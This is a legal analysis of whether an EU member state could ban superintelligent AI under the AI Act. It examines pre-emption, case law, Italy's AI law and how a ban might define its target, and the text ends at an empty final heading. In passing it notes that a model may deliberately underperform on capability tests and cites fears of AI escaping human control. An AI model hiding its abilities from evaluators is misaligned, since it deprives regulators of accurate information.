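# Can an EU member state ban superintelligence under the AI Act?

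## The AI Act and what a ban on superintelligence would prohibit

The Artificial Intelligence Act, or AI Act, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence (AI). It sets common rules for selling and using AI in all 27 member states. In *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha contrasts the Act's binding rules with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that make up most AI governance elsewhere. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. In 2026, the European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member states vote, amended it through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*.

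Superintelligence means AI that would far outperform humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No EU law defines the term. Since late 2025, campaigners and some legislators outside the Union have called for laws against building it. Common EU rules usually stop a member state from adding its own, so whether one could pass such a law depends on what the AI Act still allows member states to regulate.

### Regulations, primacy and shared competence

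The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets a result, and each member state passes its own law to achieve it. The AI Act is a regulation, which under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) is binding in its entirety and applies directly in every member state. Companies therefore have duties under the Act without any national law to implement it, and national courts apply its text much as they would a national statute.

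If a national statute conflicts with it, the regulation prevails. The Court of Justice, the Union's highest court, settled the principle in 1964 in *Costa v ENEL*. Flaminio Costa, a Milan lawyer, had refused to pay an electricity bill in protest at Italy's nationalisation of the power companies, which he thought breached the European treaty. The Italian government argued that an Italian judge had to apply Italian law. The Court held that the member states had limited their own sovereign rights by joining, and that no later national law could override the common rules. In *Simmenthal* (1978) it added that every national judge must set the conflicting provision aside at once, without waiting for parliament to repeal it. Lawyers call this primacy, or supremacy. (Some constitutional courts, Germany's among them, claim a right to refuse in extreme cases.)

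Under primacy, a judge leaves unapplied only the provisions of a national statute that conflict with Union law. The statute is not void, and its other provisions still apply. If no provision conflicts with Union law, primacy has no effect on the statute.

How much the Union has taken over depends on the kind of power it used. In a few fields, such as customs, it has exclusive competence, meaning that only it may legislate. In the internal market, the area in which goods and services move freely between member states, competence is shared. Member states may legislate there too, but under Article 2 TFEU only to the extent that the Union has not. Their loss of power when the Union legislates is called pre-emption. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 TFEU, the internal-market article. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Council's text of the amending regulation, also cites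 that article.

A protocol to the treaties narrows the effect by providing that, when the Union acts in a shared field, it takes over only the elements that its act governs. Although the Union has regulated AI, member states may therefore still be able to legislate on it, depending on which elements of AI the Act governs.

### What the Act regulates

Under Article 1 as amended, the AI Act lays down harmonised rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them, and for placing general-purpose AI models on the market. The law firm Osborne Clarke sets out the amended text in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A model is the trained component, and a system is the product or service that someone builds on it.

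The Act defines "placing on the market" as the first time anyone supplies a model or system in the Union in the course of a commercial activity, whether for money or free of charge. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use, either to a customer or for the supplier's own use. The Act does not list training as one of these events.

The strictest rules are the ten prohibited practices in Article 5, including two added by the 2026 amendments, on sexual images of real people without their consent and on child abuse material. The others include manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images to build databases, and inferring the emotions of workers or students. Each prohibition concerns what a system does to people, not how capable it is, so a superintelligent system that did none of these things would not breach Article 5.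 None of the ten forbids developing a system. Nine cover placing a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, while the one on live facial recognition by police covers only use.

High-risk systems are the next tier below the prohibitions. They are either safety components in regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices, or systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit, policing or border control. Companies may sell these systems if they meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation and human oversight. For some other systems, such as chatbots, companies only have to be transparent with the people who interact with the system.

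A separate chapter of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which the Act defines as models of significant generality that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Every provider of such a model must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. The Act classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

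Enforcement follows the same division. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the consolidated text, lists the maximum fines, which the Act sets as a sum of money or a share of the offender's worldwide yearly turnover.

| Part of the Act | Effect | Main enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Ban on supply and use | National market surveillance authorities | €35 million or 7% |
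| High-risk systems | Supply and use under conditions | National market surveillance authorities | €15 million or 3% |
| General-purpose AI models | Supply under conditions, with more for systemic risk | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% |

The 2026 amendments slightly changed the division of responsibility between the enforcers by giving the AI Office new powers, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes.

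Once a company offered a superintelligent model in the Union, it would be a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, because it would be more general than any model now on sale and its capabilities would match or exceed the best on record. The Act does not use the term "superintelligence", but its existing rules would allow companies to supply such a model under conditions. A national ban on supply would therefore prohibit something the Act already regulates.

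### What advocates of a ban ask for

The best-known demand is the *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The statement calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". An accompanying passage describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", and lists human disempowerment, threats to national security and extinction among the concerns. The prohibition would last until there is both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence safely and controllably. The signatories include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

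The Statement gives little detail for a demand for legislation, presumably by design. It covers only development, not supply or use. It also does not specify who would decide whether the scientists agree or the public has consented. A parliament could let an expert body judge scientific agreement and decide by its own vote whether the public has consented, but it would have to write that procedure itself.

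In 2026 legislators in the UK and the US, but not in the EU, introduced bills to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) links these bills to growing fear of systems that escape human control. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation" of such systems, and that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support it. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and a backbencher's bill seldom becomes law without government support. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the American bill. According to their press release, which the *Orlando Advocate* reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal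 Agency*, it would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for offenders.

No government, parliament or party in the EU appears to have called for a ban on superintelligence in 2026, although the English, German and French press could easily have missed a motion in one of the smaller countries. Konstantin von Notz, deputy leader of the Greens in the German Bundestag, came closest, though his demand was broader and less definite. In a guest article with his office manager Jörn Pohl, summarised in *Von Notz fordert Moratorium für neue KI-Anwendungen*, he wrote that a moratorium on new AI applications could hardly be avoided any longer.

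His parliamentary group asked for less. Its motion called for binding safety requirements for autonomous systems and for systems that further develop themselves or other AI, and for a study of how to switch them off in an emergency. The Deutscher Bundestag's summary, *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026), mentions no ban. In an earlier debate, the Social Democrat Karl Lauterbach wanted developers to slow down their work on new models (*Rhein-Zeitung*, *KI-Debatte im Bundestag*, 2026). In France, the left-wing deputy René Pilato tabled a bill with ethical principles modelled on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and a new national AI authority. *Pour encadrer l'IA, La France insoumise convoque Isaac Asimov* (Oury, 2026) describes limits and controls in the bill, but no prohibition of superintelligence.

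The EU institutions also appear to have stopped short of calling for a ban. The European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for, among other things, an international agreement on technologies with global security implications, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports no call for a ban. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the Parliament in September 2026 that AI company chiefs thought it "time to slow down" on self-improving models, as Help Net Security reported in *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026). Her proposed response, set out in the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), was to bring the leading laboratories together to discuss how Europe can support their efforts to "pace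 the frontier".

Advocates of a ban consider this a different and inadequate policy. Andrea Miotti heads ControlAI, the non-profit that drafted the British bill. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he argues that reaching superintelligence more slowly does not reduce the danger of reaching it, and that other AI development can continue under a ban. His argument assumes that nobody could use the extra time to learn how to control such a system, a premise that much of the industry rejects. It also assumes that legislators can distinguish superintelligence from other AI.

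### A national statute in three clauses

Suppose that the parliament of one member state accepts the case for a ban and passes a short statute:

1. No one may train a superintelligent AI model in this country.
2. No one may supply a superintelligent AI model, or a system built on one, to anyone in this country.
3. No one may use a superintelligent AI system in this country.

The three clauses would ban training, supply and use, which correspond roughly to development, deployment and operation in Sobel's bill. The British parliament can prohibit all three regardless of what the AI Act covers, because it legislates outside the Union. The imagined parliament has to take the Act's coverage into account, and its clauses have different legal positions under the Act.

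The supply ban overlaps most with the Act. Placing on the market triggers the Act's rules for models and is one of the main triggers for systems. A developer that had met every duty for a model with systemic risk could sell it in 26 member states but would commit an offence in the 27th. The use ban also overlaps, since Article 1 covers the use of AI systems and Article 5 already forbids some uses. A court would have to decide whether a member state may forbid more. The training ban differs because the Act's rules on general-purpose models bind only once a model goes on the market, and Article 2 excludes research and development before that point. Once the rules bind, the provider must document how it trained the model. Other Union law, above all the treaty rules on free movement, may still limit a national ban on training.

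Part of the statute could survive, since judges set aside only the provisions that conflict with EU law. If the training ban alone stood, no laboratory in the country could build superintelligence, but residents could buy it from a laboratory in a neighbouring country. That would meet the Statement's terms, which require only a prohibition on development. It would do little to reduce the danger Miotti describes, since he holds that superintelligence built anywhere threatens every nation.

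### Replacing "superintelligence" with a testable criterion

The three clauses are unusable as drafted. The European Court of Human Rights interprets Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU country, as requiring that people be able to know in advance what the criminal law forbids. A developer could not tell from the Statement's description how much better than humans "significantly" means, or which tasks a system may fail at and still succeed at "essentially all" of them. The training ban is also hard to enforce in time, because nobody can measure what a model can do before it exists. If the offence is training a superintelligent model, it could be proved only once the model that the law was meant to prevent existed.

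Computing power avoids that problem. A developer plans the number of operations before a training run begins, and an inspector can estimate it from the number of chips and the hours they ran. The AI Act already uses a threshold measured in operations, and the Sanders–Casar bill uses the same figure. Rochefort (2026) reports in *Pause obligatoire, prison, destruction des modèles* that the bill would pause work on models trained with at least 10^25 operations.

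But training a model with more than 10^25 operations does not make it a superintelligence. The Act allows companies to sell models above that threshold, and a provider can argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities despite exceeding it. The American bill uses the figure only for the pause. Its permanent ban covers AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains" or could destroy or disempower humanity. A statute could set a much higher threshold, but nobody knows at what scale superintelligence would appear, and better training methods keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability. Any fixed threshold will cover some harmless models and eventually miss dangerous ones.

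Alternatively, the statute, or a regulation under it, could define superintelligence by measured capability. It would name tests and a score, and a model above that score would count as superintelligent. This definition suits the supply and use bans, because by then there is a finished model to test. It suits the training ban only if developers must test at intervals during training and stop when the model reaches the score. Test results also vary with the tools and time that examiners allow, and a model may perform below its ability, either by accident or because its developer trained it to.

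Sobel's bill instead defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes the definition: a system that can seriously damage the country's security because of its capability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the responsible human authorities. This definition captures the advocates' fears better than a number does, and it ties the ban to national security, which the AI Act leaves to the member states, but it is no easier to test. The drafters seem to have recognised this, since the bill also provides for monitoring and restricting "precursors", the resources and inputs that could contribute to superintelligence.

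The choice of criterion also affects how the imagined statute would interact with the AI Act. A threshold of 10^25 operations would ban the models for which the Act presumes systemic risk and sets conditions of sale, including ordinary commercial products. A demanding capability test would spare those products and might not cover any model for years. The statute would still fall within the Act's scope, because any model that met the test would be a general-purpose AI model once someone placed it on the market.

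## National bans on supplying or using AI that the Act already covers

Primacy determines which law a judge applies when EU and national law conflict. Pre-emption determines whether the member state still had the power to pass its law in the first place. A national ban can fail for lack of that power even if companies could obey both laws. For example, a developer could comply with both the AI Act and a national supply ban by staying out of that country, but the ban might still be unlawful because the Union has already set the terms on which the developer may sell there.

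### The pre-emption test

Pre-emption comes from Article 2(2) TFEU, under which member states regain their power to legislate if the Union stops exercising its own, for instance by repealing a law. The article does not specify how much national power a single Union law removes. On a broad reading, a directive on paint labels could end all national power to regulate paint.

Protocol No 25, which the Treaty of Lisbon added to the EU treaties, limits pre-emption of national law to "those elements governed by the Union act in question". Most disputes are therefore about what counts as an element. A government defending a ban on superintelligence would define the element narrowly, as whether such AI should be available at all, and argue that no article of the AI Act deals with it. A developer would define it broadly, as the conditions for selling very capable models. The protocol has no rule for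 choosing between these definitions, so the Court of Justice looks at the wording, structure and purpose of the Union law.

If the national law touches an element that the Union law governs, the Court asks how completely the Union has harmonised it. Minimum harmonisation requires member states to meet the Union standard but lets them demand more, while exhaustive harmonisation, also known as maximum or full harmonisation, lets them demand neither more nor less. Union laws rarely state which kind they are, so the Court infers it from signs such as a clause forbidding member states to restrict products that comply, very detailed requirements, or a clause permitting stricter national rules.

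*Ratti* (1979) is a classic example. Tullio Ratti's firm sold solvents and varnishes in Italy and labelled them as two European directives required. Italy prosecuted him under an older statute that required more information on the label, including how much benzene, toluene and xylene the product contained. The solvents directive forbade member states to obstruct the sale of solvents that met its labelling rules. The Court concluded that Italy could not impose stricter, more detailed or even just different conditions on those solvents, whether they were imported or made in Italy. Ratti lost on the varnishes because the deadline for implementing the second directive had not yet passed, so Italian law still applied.

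*Ratti* concerned only the classification, packaging and labelling of solvents. The judgment did not stop Italy from regulating other matters, such as where workers could use them. The Court was already reasoning element by element thirty years before Protocol No 25 took effect.

In *DocMorris* (2003), by contrast, EU law had left Germany free to legislate. Germany prohibited mail-order sales of medicines, and a Dutch online pharmacy was selling them by post to customers there. The EU directive on distance selling expressly let member states ban the distance sale of certain goods, medicines in particular, so the Court went on to test the German ban against the treaty rules on free movement. It upheld the ban only for prescription medicines. The Court would apply those rules to a national ban on superintelligence only if it first found that the AI Act did not pre-empt the ban.

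### The supply ban

The supply ban in the imagined statute forbids an activity that the AI Act regulates in detail. If a provider has met every duty in the Act's chapter on general-purpose models and a member state still prohibits the sale, that state is in the same position as Italy in *Ratti*, though its ban is more restrictive than the fuller label Italy wanted.

The comparison is imperfect because the solvents directive had a binding article on free movement and the AI Act has none. The closest equivalent is the statement in recital 1, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, that the Act prevents member states from restricting the marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Recitals explain a law and guide its interpretation but are not binding, and this one mentions systems, not models. A government's lawyers would certainly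 make both points, but they would still have to explain why the Union set uniform conditions for selling models if each member state could refuse the sale.

Lawyers defending a ban might do better to argue from its purpose, but the Act's text makes this difficult. They could claim that the Act deals with ordinary commercial risks, while the ban deals with a different element, humans losing control of machines. However, the Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to public security and to "society as a whole". Recital 110 lists risks that deserve attention, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. The Union legislature thus considered the kind of danger that advocates of a ban have in mind, and responded with evaluation, mitigation and incident reporting. A national parliament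 that preferred prohibition would still be legislating on the same element.

The Act's enforcement rules support the same conclusion. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the chapter on general-purpose models, and Article 93 lets it require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. National authorities may ask the Commission to use its powers. If a member state banned supply, its prosecutors could take a model off the market even though the Commission had examined it and left it on sale.

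Article 88 does not settle the matter, however, because it reserves to the Commission only the enforcement of the Act's own chapter, and a prosecutor who enforced a national ban would be enforcing a different law. According to Springlex's *Article 88* (2024), the Commission must also hand the work to the AI Office without affecting the division of competences between the Union and the member states. The article is better read as evidence that the legislature intended one supervisor and one set of decisions for the whole market.

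The EU's 2026 amending regulation extended this arrangement from models to many of the systems built on them. Under the new Article 75(1), the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it uses. This rule covers the leading laboratories' chatbots and agents. Exceptions include systems in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has four months to say whether it will.

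Another new paragraph requires the AI Office to notify a country's national authority before prohibiting or restricting such a system on that country's market. The legislature therefore foresaw that a system might be removed from a single national market. It gave that decision to the AI Office, which can make it only to enforce the Act.

A court would therefore very likely find that the Act pre-empts the supply ban. The ban would then need an exception, such as the treaty procedure for stricter national rules or the reservation for national security.

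### Where the Act permits stricter national law

The Act lets member states set stricter rules than its own in three places. Two concern biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance by their faces or other bodily features. Article 5 forbids the police to do this live in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law authorising them. *Recital 37*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, states that member states "remain free" to authorise only some of these uses, or none. Article 5(5) also lets them pass more restrictive laws on remote biometric identification, and Article 26(10) lets them do the same for identification from recordings.

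The third permission is for laws that protect workers. Article 2(11), which the law firm Garrigues quotes, allows national laws that are "more favourable to employees" in protecting their rights when employers use AI. A member state could probably rely on it to ban employers from using a superintelligent system to monitor, assess or dismiss staff. It is unlikely to cover a ban on using the same system to design medicines, even if some chemists lost their jobs as a result.

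A developer challenging a national ban would argue that these permissions imply a general rule that member states need authorisation to restrict the use of AI. If they could restrict it as they pleased, they would not have needed permission to restrict facial recognition. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators often write such clauses to reassure a worried government or to remove doubt. Recital 1 strengthens it by requiring explicit authorisation for national restrictions. Recital 37 also supports it by describing the Act's framework as "exhaustive", although the word may refer only to the rules on biometric identification. The 2026 amendments left all three permissions unchanged and did not add one for very capable AI.

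EU tobacco law contains the kind of permission a national ban on superintelligence would need. Article 24 of the Tobacco Products Directive (2014) begins with a free-movement clause, which bars member states from restricting the sale of compliant products for reasons related to what the directive regulates. Its third paragraph, however, lets a member state prohibit "a certain category of tobacco or related products" if the country's specific situation and the need to protect public health justify the ban. The government must notify the Commission, which has six months to approve or reject the ban. If the Commission does not respond in that time, the ban counts as approved. Belgium used this procedure to ban disposable e-cigarettes from January 2025, and France banned them a few weeks later.

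No article of the AI Act lets a member state prohibit a category of model or system in this way. The omission probably matters in court, because the institutions that wrote the tobacco clause in 2014 also wrote the AI Act ten years later and could have copied the clause. A similar clause might not have helped much, though, because a country can point to an unusual number of teenagers who vape but would struggle to show that superintelligence endangers its own population more than its neighbours'.

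### The use ban

Article 1 of the AI Act harmonises the use of AI systems as well as their supply, whereas most Union product law leaves use to the member states. Union rules determine which cars manufacturers may sell, for example, while each country sets its own speed limits. If the AI Act also left use to the member states, a country could allow the sale of superintelligent systems but forbid people to use them.

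The Act has few rules on use, however. Businesses and public bodies that use high-risk systems have a list of duties, but someone who uses a general-purpose assistant for ordinary office work need only support AI literacy among staff, disclose deepfakes, and avoid the practices prohibited in Article 5. Whether the Act pre-empts a use ban depends largely on how a court interprets the absence of other rules on use.

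The Court dealt with a similar problem in *Total Belgium* (2009). The oil company Total gave motorists free breakdown assistance when they bought at least 25 litres of fuel, and a rival provider of breakdown services sued under a Belgian law that banned combined offers to consumers. The EU directive on unfair commercial practices lists in an annex the practices that are unfair in all circumstances, and combined offers are not among them. The Court held that Belgium could not impose a general ban on a practice outside the annex, even to protect consumers better. Article 5 of the AI Act looks like a similar list, and it does not include using a superintelligent system.

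But the consumer directive also has a general fairness test, which judges apply case by case to practices outside the annex, so it governs every commercial practice towards consumers. Article 5 has no such test. If a use of AI falls outside its list and is neither high-risk nor subject to a transparency duty, the Act often has no rule for it beyond the one on AI literacy. A member state could argue that the Act does not govern such a use, and that under Protocol No 25 the Union has therefore not exercised its competence over it.

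The 2026 amendments weaken that argument somewhat. The amending regulation notes that the list in Article 5 is under regular review, so the Union has a procedure for deciding that a use has become intolerable. The Union legislature also drew the two new prohibitions narrowly. A person breaks the rule on intimate images only by using a system for the purpose of making them. Using the same system for something lawful is not prohibited, even if the provider never installed the safeguards that the Act requires. A national ban on using any superintelligent system, for whatever purpose, would prohibit all use of a system that is capable of harm, an approach the Union legislature declined to take.

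Some of the Act's recitals favour the member state. Under recital 63, a system's high-risk classification does not mean that its use is lawful under "national law compatible with Union law". The recital gives the example of national rules on polygraphs and similar tools, which suggests that a country may outlaw a kind of tool even though the Act regulates AI versions of it. The wording is partly circular, because the dispute is about whether a use ban is compatible with Union law. The amending regulation also confirms that the new prohibitions do not prevent prosecution under other laws, including criminal law.

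These passages are best read as distinguishing general laws from laws aimed at AI. A fraud statute applies whatever tools the fraudster uses, and the Act was never meant to displace it. The use ban specifically forbids using a type of AI, so the Act probably pre-empts it for businesses and public bodies, though a court would have more room to disagree on this than on the supply ban.

Article 2(10) excludes the obligations of people who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. Since the Act imposes no duties on them, the defence based on Protocol No 25 is strongest for the ban on private use. But if a court upheld only this part of the ban, people could use a system at the office that they were forbidden to use at home. A judge might well avoid that odd result by finding that recital 1 covers all use, including private use.

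### The scholarly debate

The view that the Act displaces national law far beyond its own list of duties predates the Act. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) observed in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the Commission's original proposal covered AI systems in general, defined broadly enough to include much ordinary software, but placed most of its duties on high-risk systems. If the harmonisation is exhaustive and extends as far as the scope, member states lose the power to regulate AI that the Union itself hardly regulates.

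The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Expert explainer* illustrates their argument with targeted marketing by private companies, which the proposal treated as minimal risk, and deepfakes, for which it required only transparency. The University of Aberdeen's response to the proposal quoted the article's warning of "significant consequences on the space for Member State action".

The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, but Parliament and Council added one during the negotiations. Because the Act now has detailed rules on supplying these models, a court can find a national ban on supplying superintelligence pre-empted without deciding whether the Act also pre-empts national rules on matters it does not regulate. To find a ban on use pre-empted, a court would still have to decide that it does.

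Later work on the final text mostly agrees with the 2021 article. Smuha also says the Act prevents national restrictions that it does not authorise. *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, goes further and calls the Act a "constitutional oddity". According to its abstract, the Act's primary effect is probably to displace national power over AI, because it occupies nearly the whole policy space for AI systems but places obligations on only a fraction of them. The article describes this effect without criticising maximum harmonisation, which achieves the Union's aim of keeping its market from fragmenting.

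No scholar seems to have argued at length that a member state could prohibit a type of AI. In the *European Business Law Review*, Zorzi Galgano characterises the Act's rules as "harmonized rather than fully uniform" and stresses how much the Act relies on existing frameworks such as consumer law. That view leaves some room for national differences but falls well short of that claim.

A defender of a national ban would have to start from Protocol No 25, which refers to elements "governed" by a Union act. One can reasonably doubt that a law governs an activity it has no provision on. The standard reply is that a legislature can also govern an activity by deciding to leave it free. Both positions are coherent, but the reply is more convincing for activities that the text shows the legislature considered and chose not to restrict, such as lawful uses of image generators, than for uses that nobody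 discussed. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on how far the AI Act pre-empts national law, so for now the best evidence of how the institutions read the Act comes from Italy.

### Italy's AI law and the Commission's opinion

Italy was the first member state to attempt its own general AI law. The government introduced the bill on 20 May 2024, according to BioDiritto's *Italy* (2025), and sent it to the Commission under the procedure for notifying national technical rules. On 5 November 2024 the Commission replied with a detailed opinion, a formal objection that a draft may obstruct free movement in the internal market.

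The law firm Hogan Lovells reports that the Commission stressed the need to align with the Act. Another firm, ADVANT Nctm, says the Commission's remarks found the original text excessively restrictive. Its restrictions were modest compared with a ban. The first draft had its own definitions of AI systems and models. Hogan Lovells contrasts the Act with Italian proposals, including one to make companies identify and track the sources from which their AI learns and mark AI-generated content. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy, and its transparency rules are narrower. As in *Ratti*, the national rule would have been more detailed than the Union's on a subject the Union had already covered.

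The Italian parliament gave way on much of this. The Senate deleted the separate definitions in March 2025, and *Le definizioni nella legge italiana*, a commentary on the enacted text, confirms that Article 2 refers to the Act instead. The Chamber of Deputies made further changes on 25 June. *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche* (Agrati, 2025) discusses them under a subtitle about whether the bill accompanies the European regulation or obstructs it. The resulting Law 132 of 23 September 2025 requires courts to interpret it in conformity with the Act and provides that it creates no obligations for AI systems or general-purpose models beyond those in the Act. A law banning superintelligence could not consistently include that second provision, because the ban would itself be a further obligation.

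Italy nevertheless kept several rules on who may use AI and for what. Lawyers, accountants and other professionals may use AI only to support their own intellectual work, which must predominate. Judges must decide questions of law, fact and evidence themselves. Children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI. It is also a crime to harm someone by spreading a deepfake of them without their consent. A Verfassungsblog post raises the possibility that Italy's approach could cause the fragmentation that the Act was designed to prevent, but the Commission does not appear to have taken Italy to court over these rules.

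The Italian case is only moderate evidence, because the Commission gave its opinion on a draft, nine months before the Act's rules on general-purpose models began to apply, and only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation of the Act. Still, the Commission objected to Italy's draft as too restrictive, so it would hardly accept a prohibition on the most capable models. The provisions that Italy kept regulate how a profession or a court does its work, protect children, or punish harm to a victim, and none of them takes an AI system off the market. A member state could similarly forbid judges, doctors or civil servants to hand their decisions to a superintelligent system. Such a rule would have a much better chance in court than the general ban on use, but companies could still sell superintelligence and most people could still use it.

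## National bans on training and internal use before a model reaches the market

The imagined statute's training ban would forbid companies from building a superintelligent model, even one they never intend to sell. It is the most likely of the three clauses to be allowed, because the AI Act expressly excludes most laboratory work done before a model reaches customers.

### What the Act excludes

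The broadest exclusion is in Article 2(8), which says the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before a company places them on the market or puts them into service. A model learns from a huge body of data in pre-training and is then refined in post-training. Apollo Research, which tests advanced models for dangerous behaviour, concludes that both phases fall outside the Act if they precede any deployment. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, leaves open whether the exclusion covers all of this work or only some of it. A court would struggle, though, to explain why a training run is not "development".

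The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation. Laboratories doing excluded work must still follow other Union law, such as data protection rules.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of ...". This exemption continues after deployment, but few commercial models could qualify, because a company that also sells a model has a second purpose. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, concludes that the Act regulates only models that reach the EU market. Osborne Clarke's comparison confirms that the 2026 amendments did not change any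 of these provisions.

### The argument for national freedom

Protocol No 25 helps a government more with the training ban than with the use ban. For the training ban, the government can cite an article under which the Act does not apply, rather than argue from the absence of a rule.

The Court of Justice accepted similar reasoning in *Moteurs Leroy Somer* (2009). After an overheated alternator set fire to a generator at a hospital in Lyon, the maintenance company paid for the damage and sued the alternator's manufacturer. The EU directive on product liability covered damage to property only if the property was for private use, so it did not cover the hospital's equipment. The Court had already held that the directive exhaustively harmonised the matters it covered. It still let France make manufacturers liable without proof of fault for damage to professional property, because the directive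 did not cover such damage. By analogy, the AI Act may exhaustively harmonise the rules on marketed AI and still leave training to the member states.

The analogy is imperfect because a training ban would stop an activity that the Union may have wanted to protect. France, by contrast, had extended the directive's rule to more victims, and nothing suggested that the Union wanted them to go without compensation.

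A government could also cite Article 4(3) TFEU, which concerns research, technological development and space. Under it, the Union may run programmes in these fields, but its use of that competence "shall not result in Member States being prevented from exercising theirs", so Union research policy does not pre-empt national law. This protection applies only when the Union uses its research competence, not when it legislates for the internal market, as it did in the AI Act. The Union can restrict research under its internal-market powers, and did so in its 2010 directive on laboratory animals.

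Article 4(3) is more useful as evidence of how the treaties divide power. The treaties leave member states broadly free to decide what research to allow, so a court should expect clear wording before it finds that an internal market law took that freedom away. Member states use this freedom differently. Germany makes it a crime to create human embryos for research, while Belgium permits it under conditions. The Union accepts such differences in its funding programme, Horizon Europe, which may not fund an activity in a member state that forbids it.

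### The argument that research must stay free

Recital 1 is a serious obstacle to a national ban on training. In it, the European Union (2024) described the Act as a uniform framework "in particular for the development" of AI systems, as well as for their supply and use. Under the recital, member states may not restrict development unless the Act explicitly authorises them to, and no article authorises a national ban on training.

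Developers could also cite recital 25 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), which explains the research exclusions by the need to support innovation, respect freedom of science and avoid undermining research and development. They could argue that the Union legislature considered whether to regulate laboratories and decided to leave them free, so a member state that closed them would defeat that decision just as much as if it contradicted a rule.

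The structure of Article 2 somewhat supports this reading. Its paragraphs on national security and workers preserve national powers, but those on research do not. Article 2(8) requires laboratories to comply with "applicable Union law" and does not mention national law.

If that last point were right, laboratories could ignore national employment and planning law, which nobody thinks they can do. Recital 25 also helps developers less than it first appears to, because its aim that "this Regulation" should not affect research before deployment limits the Union's own law, not national law. If the Act stopped member states from regulating research, it would itself affect research considerably, though in the developers' favour.

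The EU has protected researchers from stricter national rules before, in its directive on laboratory animals. The directive regulates the experiments themselves and lets member states keep stricter rules protecting animals that were in force on 9 November 2010, which implies that they may not add new ones. The AI Act does not regulate training runs in this way, and it sets no date after which member states may not add restrictions.

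### How much recital 1 can prove

The Court has long limited the legal effect of recitals. In *Casa Fleischhandels* (1989) it held that a recital may help interpret a rule but cannot itself be a rule. In *Nilsson* (1998) it held that the preamble to an act has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. In *Puppinck* (2019) it accepted that recitals are important evidence of what the legislature intended, but it would not let them support an interpretation clearly contrary to the text. Pistillo also cites *Secab* (2026) in this line of cases.

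A developer who relies on recital 1 therefore has to reconcile it with the articles. Article 1 does not list development among the activities to be harmonised, and Article 2(8) excludes development before deployment. To find the training ban pre-empted, a judge would have to let the Act block national law on an excluded activity on the basis of a recital alone. The treaty removes national power only where the Union has exercised its own, and the articles are the best evidence of where it did so. They therefore matter even though a developer could argue that pre-emption follows from the treaty and no article needs to provide for it.

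Recital 1 can also be read more narrowly, in a way that contradicts nothing. Before high-risk systems go on sale, they must meet the Act's requirements for how companies develop them, including the quality of the training data. A member state that demanded different training data for the same systems would restrict their "development" in a way that the Act governs. On this reading, the recital prevents member states from adding such rules and has no bearing on whether a laboratory may train a given model at all.

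### Duties that begin during training

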